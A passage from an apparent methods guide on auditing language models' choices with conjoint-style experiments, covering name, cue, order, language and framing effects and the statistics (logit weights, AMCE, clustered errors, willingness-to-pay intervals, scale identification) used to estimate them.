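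In hiring, the effects of names are smaller and have changed direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of identical candidate profiles with distinctively Black or White names. The models saw one profile at a time and decided whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen, so order within a pair could not matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs and favoured the White name in 953 of those, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names, up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Most later models also favoured women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarizes Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, which found preferences for women in nearly all of them.

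Exact copies make these comparisons easy to interpret. *FAIRE* (2025) instead had models rank résumés side by side, each adapted from a different original so that the models would not see near-duplicates. A single ranking therefore reflects both the name and the rest of the résumé, and isolating the name's effect requires averaging over many rankings. Neither design shows how many years of experience a name is worth, because that would require varying both name and experience in the same tasks.

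### What a sentence is worth in money

Sellers can add a sentence to a listing more easily than they can change their brand. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured what such sentences are worth. They wrote 12 pairs of fictional products, six of headphones and six of coffee machines. The products in each pair had the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, but one product's description included an extra sentence, or cue, such as a claim that it was a best-seller.

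They then raised the price of the product with the cue in eight steps, from 0% to 26% above its rival, and recorded how often the model still recommended it. The cue's price-equivalent is the premium at which the model recommended that product half the time. Each pair appeared 24 times at each price, with the cue on each product equally often and the product carrying it listed first in half of the trials. The main audit had 113,472 trials on seven models, with GPT-4o tested on the full set of cues. These are GPT-4o's results for headphones.

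| Sentence added to one product | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
| The 10,000-customer claim below, with a neutral sentence of similar length on the rival | at least 95% | 10.6% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
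| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." The rival has "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." | 72% | 22.3% |

The price-equivalents of the first six cues range from 1.6% to 21.4%, even though GPT-4o chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for each of them when prices were equal. On a $130 pair of headphones, a serial number is worth about $2.60 and the strongest best-seller claim is worth about $28.

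Choice rates hide this because they can't go above 100%. In a logit model, a cue with γ = 5 wins 99.3% of ties and one with γ = 10 wins 99.995%. GPT-4o chose the option with the 10,000-customer claim in all 144 trials, which only rules out values of γ below about 3.9. Raising the price moves the choice back towards an even split, where differences in γ are visible again.

The 10,000-customer claim was still worth 10.6% when the rival product had a neutral sentence of similar length, so most of its effect came from its content rather than from the extra text. When both products had neutral sentences, the difference was worth only 0.9%.

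A price-equivalent is the threshold at which the share crosses one half for a particular prompt, set of products and rival description, averaged over both orders. It is not an attribute weight converted into dollars. In the simplest model it equals γ divided by the weight on price, so it can be large because the cue is strong or because the model barely reacts to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing headphones with the 10,000-customer claim even at more than double the price. But with no cue, it chose the pricier of two identical products 44% of the time when the prices differed by 10%, so its result mostly reflects indifference to price.

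The last row of the table shows that the sentence about buyers keeping the headphones won fewer ties than the stock warning but had a price-equivalent 14 times as large. A logit model with one price weight and one scale could not produce this result, because the cue with the larger γ would come out ahead on both measures. Buecheler and colleagues did find very different price slopes across the three conditions, about −1.1 per percentage point with no cue, −0.3 with the 10,000-customer claim and −0.1 with the keep-or-return wording.

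So the cues did more than add a constant. Either they made price count for less, which is a δᵣ, or they made the choices noisier. We can't tell which from this experiment, because only price varied and the likelihood-ratio test needs at least two attributes. Varying the star rating as well would distinguish the two explanations. If the slope on ratings shrank by the same factor as the slope on price, the cause would be noise.

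The exact percentages are also less stable than you might expect from the number of trials. The price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim was about 10% for one pair of headphones and above 26% for another. It ranged from 10.2% to 17.7% across four phrasings of the question. The four best-seller claims had the same order of strength under every phrasing.

### How order can look like indifference

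If a model always picks the first room and the researcher shows every pair in both orders, each room wins exactly half of the time, as it would on average if the model chose at random. In the headphone audit, Llama 3.1 8B picked the first product in about 97% of trials.

A milder order bias also distorts the results. Suppose Room A has the 0.4 advantage from the earlier example, so that it should win 60% of the time, and being listed first adds π = 3 to a room's value. Room A then wins 97% of the time when it comes first and 7% when it comes second, for an average of 52%. Showing both orders keeps the bias from favouring either room, but averaging over them hides most of the real preference. A logit model without the position term would estimate an advantage of about 0.07, and including the term would recover the 0.4.

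The position term can be estimated if and only if the order indicator is not a linear combination of the item comparisons. *DIAL* (2026) gives this condition for the same kind of model, fitted to language models that judge pairs of answers. If Room A always comes before Room B and those are the only two rooms, no amount of data can separate A's quality from the effect of its position. Showing the pair in both orders makes it possible to estimate the two separately.

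*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports large order effects in its reanalysis of experiments in which models chose between human-written and model-written texts. The share of choices that went to the first-listed text ranged from 11% to 92% across runs. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions it had written itself, order alone decided 72% of the items. The model chose its own text in 63% of all trials, but on 83% of the items where it chose the same text in both orders.

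The direction of the bias can also vary between tasks for the same model. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Jev slightly favoured the second statement in one political science study and had almost no bias in another. In the headphone and coffee machine audit, it picked the first product in 60% of trials. A correction estimated on one kind of question can therefore increase the bias on another.

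Labels need to be shuffled as well as positions, and separately from them. If the first room is always "A", a preference for the letter A can't be distinguished from a preference for the first position. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separated the two effects in long lists of numbered candidates by reversing the numbering. The models still favoured candidates near the top, so the cause was mainly position rather than a preference for low numbers.

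*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets order bias more charitably, suggesting that a model that always answers "A" may be expressing indifference when it has to choose but has no real preference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% share for each option, and doing so made the fitted utilities match the choices much better in a wide range of models.

The headphone audit supports this reading for some models and contradicts it for others. When identical products had equal prices, the one listed first nearly always won. A price difference of 1% was enough to cancel this advantage for GPT-4o, and 1.2% was enough for Claude Sonnet 4.6, as expected if position only breaks ties. But GPT-4o mini needed a 14% difference, and even 80% was not enough for Nova Micro, so position does more than break ties in these models. Both kinds of model average 50% across the two orders at equal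 prices, so a study should report the share for each order separately and check how quickly the bias disappears as the options become less alike.

### Asking in another language

A user's choice of language is another presentation factor, and it can matter more than any sentence in a listing. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had six models act as assistants to a user who had just arrived at an appointment and could get part of the fee back by waiting an extra hour. They varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000, estimated the amount at which each model accepted half the time, and then translated the prompt.

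| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

The amount rose in 16 of the 18 translations. Cedro and colleagues doubt that the models are inferring where the user lives and adjusting for local prices, because the pattern doesn't follow the cost of living. Local prices also seem unlikely to explain why Llama accepts less than €1 for an hour of an English speaker's time but rejects €1,000 on behalf of a Chinese speaker.

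Like the price-equivalents, these amounts are thresholds. A higher one could mean that the model puts less weight on money in that language, puts more weight on time, or is more reluctant to say yes. Varying both the refund and the waiting time in every language would help separate these explanations. The researchers varied both in their main English experiment, but their translated prompts all asked about a 60-minute wait.

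Smaller changes also affected the amounts. Writing the request in the first person cut GPT-4o's amount from €5.32 to €2.49 but raised DeepSeek's from €1.82 to €4.41. Claude's amount was €11.09 when the request left gender out, €8.87 when it mentioned that the user was a woman, and €8.57 when it mentioned that the user was a man. Mentioning gender at all had a larger effect than which gender was mentioned, and the experiment could show this only because it included a version without gender. Name-swap studies benefit from a version with no name for the same reason.

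In one case, an extra space changed Gemini's answer from yes to no, even at temperature zero. An isolated flip like this isn't necessarily a problem, since any change can alter the answer when a model is almost indifferent between yes and no. It would be a problem if the space shifted the threshold at which the model switches from one answer to the other.

Rewording sometimes has little effect. When Monaco and colleagues had GPT-5.5 restyle product pages without changing any facts, the pages moved by an average of only 0.02 positions in the ranking. But in the headphone audit, 12 truthful rewrites of one description had effects equivalent to price differences of 2.3% to 8.0%. The five pages in the ranking task described different products, so the models had more differences to judge by than they did with two matched pairs of headphones.

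### Gains, losses and reasonable inferences

The best-known wording effect in people comes from describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested it with four scenarios, such as a disease outbreak that threatens 600 people. In the gain version, one option saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. In the loss version, the safe option is described as letting 400 people die for certain. All six models chose the safe option less often in the loss version, by 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. The topic could not explain the difference, because every scenario appeared in both versions.

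The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may matter a great deal. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices. They found that conversational models were sensitive to the order of the options and to whether they were worded as gains or losses, while reasoning models were insensitive to both. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key factor in this difference.

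Some wording effects may be sensible responses rather than errors, because two versions of a prompt can convey different information even when their literal content is the same. If a seller writes that one in ten buyers returns a product, a careful reader may wonder why the seller mentioned returns. A best-seller claim, if true, is evidence of quality.

Several results fit this account. GPT-4o gave no premium to "25% of shoppers" over "1 in 4 shoppers", which means the same thing. On coffee machines, a recommendation by coffee experts was worth 21.6%, compared with 1.9% for one by audio experts. A model that responded only to the authoritative tone would have valued the two about equally.

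Supposedly equivalent prompts are also worth checking for differences that could justify different answers. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to vote in a life-or-death scenario. Anyone who votes A survives, while anyone who votes B dies unless enough others also vote B. The share voting B was 4.3% with one wording and 68.8% with the other. But the first wording states that A is safe, while the second only implies it and adds that everyone survives if most people choose B. If all voters read the same text, there is some reason to expect more votes for B under the second wording, which would make B less risky. The result shows a large effect of wording, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the logic of the situation.

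The inference account does not easily explain other findings. A printed serial number is hardly a sign of better headphones, though using it as a tiebreaker does little harm. The order of two matched products also seems to provide no information that would justify an 80% higher price.

A direct test of the account is to state the information that models are suspected of inferring in both versions. Each headphone listing could say that nine in ten buyers keep the product and one in ten returns it, with only the order of the two facts varying. If the 22.3% premium disappeared, inference would be its likely cause. Chandramouli and Gernand ran a similar test, letting models read extra facts about the options before choosing. With two facts, the gap between gain and loss wording shrank in all six models. With four, it was down to 4 points for GPT-4.1 but back up to 66 for GPT-4o mini, above its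 original 60.

Even the reductions are hard to interpret, because most of the extra facts counted against the risky option. They pushed GPT-4.1 towards choosing the safe option nearly every time under both wordings, which left little room for a gap between the two. A cleaner test would add facts that favour neither option, or improve the risky option until the model again chose the two options about equally often.

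If an effect turns out to reflect a reasonable inference, the claim behind it belongs in the choice model as an attribute with its own weight, like a star rating. The traveller may still want to know about the effect, because the seller decides which claims appear in the listing and the assistant usually can't check them.

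## Estimating the weights from the choices

The experiment produces a table with one row per answer. Each row lists the attribute differences between the options, their order and wording, and the option the language model chose. The researcher then estimates the weights by finding the values of β that make these choices most probable.

### The log-likelihood

For any candidate weights, the logit formula gives each answer a probability. The log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of those probabilities:

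LL(β) = Σₙ ln Pₙ(β)

Here n indexes the answers, and Pₙ(β) is the probability of the option the language model chose in answer n. An answer with a predicted probability of 50% lowers the sum by 0.69, and one with a predicted probability of 1% lowers it by 4.6. Maximizing the log-likelihood therefore avoids weights that make the observed choices improbable. Terms for position, names and wording add weights to the formula.

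Suppose a language model chooses between a three-star and a four-star hotel room 100 times, with both rooms always priced at $100, and picks the four-star room 80 times. The log-likelihood is −69.3 if the weight on a star is 0, −51.3 if it is 1 and −52.7 if it is 2. It is highest, at −50.0, when the weight is 1.386. With many attributes, a computer searches for the maximum in small steps. The search can't get stuck at a lower local maximum because the logit log-likelihood has none.

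### A worked example

In simple cases, you can calculate the weights by hand. For a choice between two rooms, the logit formula sets the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal to the difference in fixed utility. If the rooms differ on one attribute, the log-odds are that attribute's weight. In this invented example, the rival is always a three-star room at $100.

| Room | How often the language model picks it | Log-odds |
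|---|---|---|
| Four stars, $100 | 80% | ln 4 = +1.386 |
| Three stars, $110 | 30% | ln(3/7) = −0.847 |
| Four stars, $110 | 63% (predicted) | 1.386 − 0.847 = +0.539 |

The star weight is 1.386 and the price weight is −0.847 per $10. A star is therefore worth 1.386 / 0.847 × $10, or about $16.40, so the language model should usually recommend the four-star room when it costs only $10 more.

Now suppose the language model picks that room only 45% of the time. Noisier answers could pull the share from 63% towards 50%, but not below it. So the star must count for less, or the price for more, when the two conflict than when each varies alone, and no single pair of weights fits all three rows.

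The computer will still return a pair of weights. With 100 tasks of each kind, the best fit is +1.10 for a star and −1.10 per $10, which makes a star worth exactly $10. The predicted shares are 75%, 25% and 50%, so every row is off by five percentage points. The errors balance because the best fit has to match the observed number of wins for rooms with the extra star (75 + 50 predicted, 80 + 45 observed) and for rooms with the higher price.

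A likelihood-ratio test can show whether the misfit is more than chance. Adding a third weight for the combination of star and price gives a statistic of 3.7, just short of the 5% cutoff of 3.84. With 400 tasks of each kind and the same shares, the statistic would be 14.7.

### The AMCE

The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, avoids the utility formula altogether. It is the average change in an option's probability of being chosen when one attribute changes level, over the other attributes as randomized. Suppose a design gives every room three or four stars and a price of $100 or $110, each with equal probability. With the original weights, the rooms would do this well against a random rival:

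| Room | Wins against a random rival |
|---|---|
| Four stars, $100 | 72.6% |
| Four stars, $110 | 55.8% |
| Three stars, $100 | 44.2% |
| Three stars, $110 | 27.4% |

Four-star rooms win 64.2% of the time on average and three-star rooms 35.8%, so the AMCE of the fourth star is 28.4 percentage points. The AMCE of the higher price is −16.8 points. The star's AMCE is much smaller than the 60-point gap in the first example (80% to 20%) because half of the competing rooms also have four stars.

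I used the logit weights to fill in the table, but a real experiment would need only counts of the choices. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) explains that an ordinary linear regression of chosen-or-not on the attribute levels also estimates the AMCE. This holds even if the attributes interact, provided the design randomizes them independently. For example, if the model chose the four-star room at $110 over the cheaper three-star room 45% of the time instead of 63%, the AMCE of a star would fall to about 24 percentage points and would still be a correct average.

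The method also assumes that earlier tasks don't influence later ones and that the order of the options doesn't matter. Running each task in a fresh conversation satisfies the first assumption. The second is often false for language models, so the AMCE has to be an average over both orders.

The AMCE's main drawback is that it depends on the other attributes in the design. If prices were $100 or $200 instead, price would decide nearly every choice between rooms with different prices, and the AMCE of a star would drop from 28 points to 15. If all rooms cost the same, it would be 30 points. The star weight is 1.386 in all three cases.

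For the same reason, dividing one AMCE by another doesn't give a reliable dollar value. With prices of $100 and $110, the ratio gives about $17 per star, close to the true $16.40, but with prices of $100 and $200 it gives about $30. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study, warns that comparisons between its AMCEs are not marginal rates of substitution, which measure how much of one attribute a person would give up for more of another.

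A hotel can use the AMCE to estimate how many more recommendations a fourth star would bring, as long as the rivals in the experiment resemble its real ones. To estimate how much extra the assistant would pay for a star, a traveller needs the logit weights and has to assume that their effects are additive.

Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, suggest using each method to check the other. If the utility model is right, the average effect it predicts should equal the AMCE, and in their three applications the two were nearly indistinguishable. This check is weak for a plain logit model with a separate weight for every level, because maximizing the likelihood already matches the predicted number of wins for each level to the observed number. In the 45% example, the totals agreed even though every row was wrong. The check can reveal that a straight-line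 price effect fits badly, but it will miss an interaction between price and stars.

### What the majority prefers

A feature can have a positive AMCE even when most voters dislike it and every respondent is perfectly rational, as Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* Political scientists often misread a positive AMCE as a sign that most voters like the feature.

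Suppose a language model chooses hotel rooms for five travellers, and the rooms vary at random between two prices and two views. For three of the travellers, it takes the cheaper room and uses the harbour view only to break ties. For the other two, it takes the room with the city view and uses price to break ties. A harbour view raises a room's chances by 25 points with each of the three and lowers them by 50 points with each of the two. The AMCE of a harbour view is therefore (3 × 25 − 2 × 50) / 5 = −5 points, although the model picks the harbour view for most of the travellers when prices are equal.

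Bansak and colleagues defended the AMCE in a 2023 reply. According to Acharya and colleagues' summary, they argued that the AMCE maps directly onto vote shares and that researchers should choose the quantity that fits their question. In the hotel example, −5 points is the correct answer for a hotel manager who wants to know how a harbour view affects total bookings, but not for someone who wants to know how many travellers would get a harbour view if nothing else differed.

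Both sides are right about the arithmetic, but they disagree mostly about which question matters. The disagreement has little bearing on one language model with one prompt, since there is no population to have a majority, but it matters when a researcher pools answers across user descriptions, prompts or models. In an experiment on political candidates, gender had an average effect near zero, but Acharya and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that 83% of respondents preferred female candidates.

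Human surveys rarely collect enough answers from each person to estimate individual preferences directly. A language model can answer hundreds of choice tasks for each user description, so the simplest approach is to estimate the weights for each description separately before averaging.

### Token probabilities

With people, a researcher sees only the choice, but with some language models the researcher can also see the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the prompt asks for A or B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.76, B 0.19 and everything else 0.05. Between A and B alone, the probability of A is 0.76 / 0.95 = 80%. A single query therefore gives the log-odds of A over B, ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.386, which would take many repeated answers to estimate from the choices alone.

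Researchers commonly fit weights to such data in one of two ways. The first is a linear regression on the log-odds, which the logit model treats as a weighted sum of attribute differences. The second is to choose the weights that minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) defines its conjoint weights this second way. Minimizing the divergence gives the same weights as maximizing the log-likelihood with each task split into fractional answers, here 0.8 of an answer for A and 0.2 for B.

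The two fits can differ when the language model puts almost all its probability on one option. Probabilities of 99% and 99.99% are 4.6 apart in log-odds, which is a large gap in a linear regression but hardly changes the divergence. If the aim is to predict choices, minimizing the divergence seems more sensible.

Token probabilities are less useful when the language model reasons before answering. The reasoning has often settled the choice before the model writes the final letter, and that letter's probability applies only to that one line of reasoning. The researcher then has to sample several complete answers and count how often the model picks each option.

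Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles all log-odds, so an 80% choice becomes a 94% choice, though the trade-offs between attributes stay the same. At temperature zero, the model makes that choice every time, and if this happens in every task, no finite weight fits best. Reusens and colleagues used temperature zero, but with 240 different hotel tasks, so the differences between tasks supplied the variation the logit model needs.

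### Repeated answers and clustering

A thousand answers to each of ten tasks contain far less information than one answer to each of ten thousand different tasks. Every task has details that the listed attributes leave out, such as a particular neighbourhood or turn of phrase, and these stay the same each time the task is repeated.

Suppose the log-odds of picking the four-star room have an average of 1.386 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimation error, then depends on how the researcher allocates the ten thousand queries.

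| Design | Approximate standard error of the star weight |
|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 1,000 answers each | 0.16 |
| 1,000 tasks, 10 answers each | 0.030 |
| 10,000 tasks, 1 answer each | 0.025 |

Software that treats every answer as independent would report about 0.025 for all three designs. That is less than a sixth of the correct value for the first design.

The design effect, a formula from survey sampling that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, measures the loss. It is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per task and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same task. Here ρ is only about 0.04, but with n = 1,000 the design effect is about 41, so the ten thousand answers carry as much information as about 244 independent ones.

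Some repetition can still help. In one of Miller's examples, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. New tasks are a better use of queries if they cost no more than repeats.

Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating each task, rather than each answer, as the independent unit:

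V = G/(G − 1) · A⁻¹ (Σ_g s_g s_gᵀ) A⁻¹

V is the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, and G is the number of tasks. For the logit model, A is the information matrix from the design section, summed over all answers. For each task g, s_g is the sum of the prediction errors, each multiplied by its attribute differences. Errors in the same direction within a task accumulate before the formula squares the sum, while unrelated errors mostly cancel.

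A bootstrap does the same by simulation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters instead of single answers. For choice data, the researcher draws G tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, refits the weights, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the estimates for each weight form its interval.

A task's cluster should include both orders of the same pair, along with its paraphrases and translations. In Miller's analysis of a set of mathematics questions translated into many languages, clustering by the original question made the standard error 1.88 times as large. For a reading test with many questions per passage, the factor was 3.05. AMCE regressions need clustering even without repeats, because each pair adds two rows to the data and choosing one room means rejecting the other.

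Clustered standard errors are still unreliable when an experiment has only ten tasks. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and notes that with 11 to 20, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that clustered intervals can also fail on small evaluations and proposes a Bayesian model of the clusters instead.

Because model answers are cheap, researchers may also be tempted to keep adding tasks until a result becomes significant. Molitor and colleagues simulated experiments in which no attribute mattered and tested one effect after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. With the ordinary test, about 35% of the experiments showed a false effect at some point. Their alternative uses wider intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results, and it kept this rate below 5%.

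### Intervals for dollar values

An implied willingness to pay is an attribute's estimated weight divided by the estimated price weight, so underestimating the size of the price weight distorts the result more than overestimating it by the same amount. An estimate half the true size doubles the dollar value, while one that is one and a half times the true size reduces it by only a third.

Researchers commonly use one of three methods to get a confidence interval for the ratio. The delta method approximates the ratio with a straight line near the estimate and produces a symmetric interval. The Krinsky–Robb method draws thousands of pairs of weights from their estimated joint distribution, computes the ratio for each pair and takes the middle 95% of the results. Fieller's method tests, for every possible dollar value R, whether the star weight plus R times the price weight per dollar could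 be zero, and keeps the values that the data don't reject.

With 100 different tasks for the star and 100 for the price, the delta method gives an interval of $6.30 to $26.40 around the star's estimated value of $16.40. The other two methods give about $9 to $35. Their intervals extend further above the estimate than below it because the true price weight may be smaller than estimated.

The differences become serious when the price weight is close to zero. Suppose the language model picked the $10 more expensive room 42% of the time instead of 30%. A star would then be worth $43, and the delta method would give an interval from −$12 to $98. Fieller's method would include every value above $17, as well as values below −$184, which would require a preference for higher prices. Fieller's result better reflects the uncertainty, because 100 tasks can't rule out that price has no effect. *Estimands*,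 a chapter of a guide to conjoint software, recommends Fieller intervals for ratios of average weights.

### Interactions and shrinkage

An interaction term lets the value of one attribute depend on another. In the 45% example, an interaction of −0.74 between the fourth star and the $110 price would fit all three rows exactly. With that interaction, the star should be worth only 1.386 − 0.74 = 0.65 between two rooms that both cost $110, so the four-star room should win 66% of the time. If it still won 80% of the time, the star would be worth just as much at the higher price, and the problem would have to come from how the language model handles conflicts between attributes.

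The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of attributes and levels. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) uses a logit model with a term for every pair of levels from different attributes. For the seven hotel attributes in Reusens and colleagues' experiment, that model would need 11 ordinary weights and 48 interactions, which is a lot to estimate from 240 tasks. Even if none of the interactions existed, testing each at the 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average. It is safer to choose a few interactions in advance, or to check any discoveries on new tasks.

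Regularization limits overfitting in a choice model with many weights by penalizing large ones. Ridge regression, for instance, subtracts a multiple of the sum of squared weights from the log-likelihood. This pulls poorly estimated weights towards zero and keeps them finite even when the attributes predict every choice perfectly. The penalty's effect depends on the attributes' units, so a researcher should put them on a common scale first. The penalty also biases the weights and any dollar values calculated from them.

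Hierarchical Bayes pulls estimates towards a group average instead of zero. It assumes that each respondent has their own weights and these follow a common distribution, which the data also help to estimate. According to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), this improved individual estimates in conjoint studies with few answers per person. Suppose one user description gives a star weight of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.5, while weights across descriptions average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the standard error and standard deviation are equal, the combined estimate is halfway between the two values, at 1.5.

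A single language model with a fixed prompt has no group from which hierarchical Bayes can borrow information, so adding more tasks is a better remedy. Hierarchical Bayes is more useful for an audit of, say, 200 user descriptions with 20 tasks each. When each description has few tasks, however, its estimates understate how much the weights differ between descriptions (see *Estimands*).

Acharya and colleagues point out that averaging dollar values across descriptions is different from dividing the average weights. Suppose a star has a weight of 1 for each of two travellers, and price has a weight of −1 per $10 for the first and −0.1 per $10 for the second. A star is then worth $10 to the first and $100 to the second, or $55 on average. Dividing the average weights gives about $18. Researchers should therefore state which of the two they report.

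### Predicting held-out choices

Weights can fit the choices they were estimated from and still predict new ones badly. Researchers usually check for this by fitting the weights on some tasks and predicting the choices in others. All answers to a task, including its reversed and reworded versions, have to go in the same set, or weights that overfit that task will score too well on the test. Testing whether the weights apply to new hotels or new prices requires holding out whole hotels or price levels.

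Reusens and colleagues used no held-out tasks, saying they wanted to understand the choices rather than predict them. They reported McFadden's pseudo-R², which is one minus the ratio of the fitted model's log-likelihood to that of a model without attributes. It reached 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A high pseudo-R² mainly shows that the choices are predictable, and the measure barely separates a correct model of noisy choices from a wrong one. In the worked example, with 100 tasks of each kind, pseudo-R² is only 0.15 when the logit model is exactly right and the third room wins 63% of the time. It is 0.13 when that room wins 45% of the time and no pair of weights fits the choices.

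Accuracy on new tasks also needs a benchmark, because the choices are partly random. If a language model picks the first of two options 80%, 30% and 63% of the time in three tasks, even predictions based on the true weights would be right only 71% of the time on average. Researchers can estimate this ceiling for a given model from its token probabilities or from repeated answers to the same task.

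Comparing the logit model with a more flexible one can also show whether the logit model misses structure in the choices. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ConjointNet*, trained neural networks on about 70% of each of two sets of human choices and tested them on the rest. On dilemmas about which pedestrians a self-driving car should spare, a model with additive weights predicted 71.9% of choices correctly and the network 78.9%. On choices between cars, the figures were 61.8% and 68.8%.

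The improvement on the dilemmas is good evidence that the additive weights missed something. The result for cars is less clear, because the area under the curve rose only from 0.659 to 0.661. This measure is the chance that a model scores a randomly drawn case with one answer higher than a randomly drawn case with the other. The network may therefore have placed the cutoff between the two answers better without learning much more about what people liked.

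Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most for trade-offs. To find them, a researcher can group the held-out tasks by their attribute differences and compare the predicted and observed shares in each group. In the worked example, the predicted share would be 50% and the observed share 45% when the better room costs more, compared with 75% and 80% when both rooms cost the same.

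## What the choices can and cannot identify

A logit model can predict every held-out share correctly and its weights can still be uncertain, because different weights might have predicted the same shares. Statisticians call a quantity identified if no other value would produce the same choice probabilities. If a quantity isn't identified, more answers to the same tasks won't determine it, so the researcher has to set its value by convention or add a different kind of task.

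### Scale

In the background example, Room A's fixed utility is 0.4 higher than Room B's, and the language model picks it 60% of the time. Doubling every weight would raise the advantage to 0.8, but if the noise also doubled, the share would still be 60%. The same holds for any other factor, so choices identify only the product of the scale and the weights, according to *Nested logit* (2026). Most analysts therefore set the scale of the noise to 1, according to *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)*, and any real difference in noise then affects the estimated weights.

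This makes it risky to compare raw weights between models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. In its formula, a portfolio's utility rises with expected return and falls with risk, measured by the average squared return.

| Model | Weight on return | Weight on risk | Risk relative to return |
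|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | about −0.006 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | about −0.0004 | 0.009 |

Gemma's negative weight on risk is about 17 times as large as Llama's, but its ratio of risk weight to return weight is about half of Llama's. Across all twelve models, the weight on return varied about fortyfold, while this ratio varied less than fourfold.

For open models like these two, Buchanan and Foster read the logits, which are the raw scores a model gives each possible token before turning them into probabilities. Even the logits don't identify the scale of utility, because nobody knows how many logits correspond to one unit of utility.

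Ratios of weights do not depend on the scale, because it cancels. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, call these ratios exchange rates. An agent with an environmental exchange rate of two is indifferent between keeping two tokens and producing one unit of environmental benefit. The software package described in *logitr* (2022) can estimate dollar values directly, with the price weight taking the place of the scale. For a logit model with a single set of weights, this gives the same values as estimating the weights first and then dividing by the price weight.

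Dollar values depend on how much weight a model puts on price. If one model puts half as much weight on price as another and is otherwise identical, all its dollar values will be twice as high. It would then seem to overvalue views, refunds and breakfasts, though the simpler description is that it puts too little weight on price.

### Testing for equal trade-offs

The usual way to test whether two language models have the same weights is to compare a single logit model fitted to all the answers with separate logit models fitted to each language model's answers. *Influence of Speed Limit on Roadway Safety in Indiana* (2008) uses this test to compare groups of road accidents. With enough data, the test would reject equal weights even if the two language models differed only in how noisy their answers were.

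Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere solved this in 1993 with the two-step test used in the section on rewording to compare versions of a prompt. To compare two language models in the same way, the researcher multiplies the second model's attribute differences by a free factor in the pooled fit, which absorbs any difference in noise. The researcher can find that factor by trying a range of values and keeping the one that fits best.

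The first test, for equal trade-offs, has (M − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom, where M is the number of models and K is the number of weights. For twelve models and two weights, that is 11. The second test, for equal scales, has M − 1 degrees of freedom.

The second test makes no sense if the first one rejects. If one model's price weight is half of another's and all other weights match, the choices fit two explanations equally well. Either price counts for half as much in the first model, or that model is twice as noisy and everything except price counts for twice as much. Plotting one model's weights against the other's helps to find the source of a rejection. If only the noise differs, the points lie near a straight line through the origin. If an attribute's point is far from the line, the models trade off that attribute differently.

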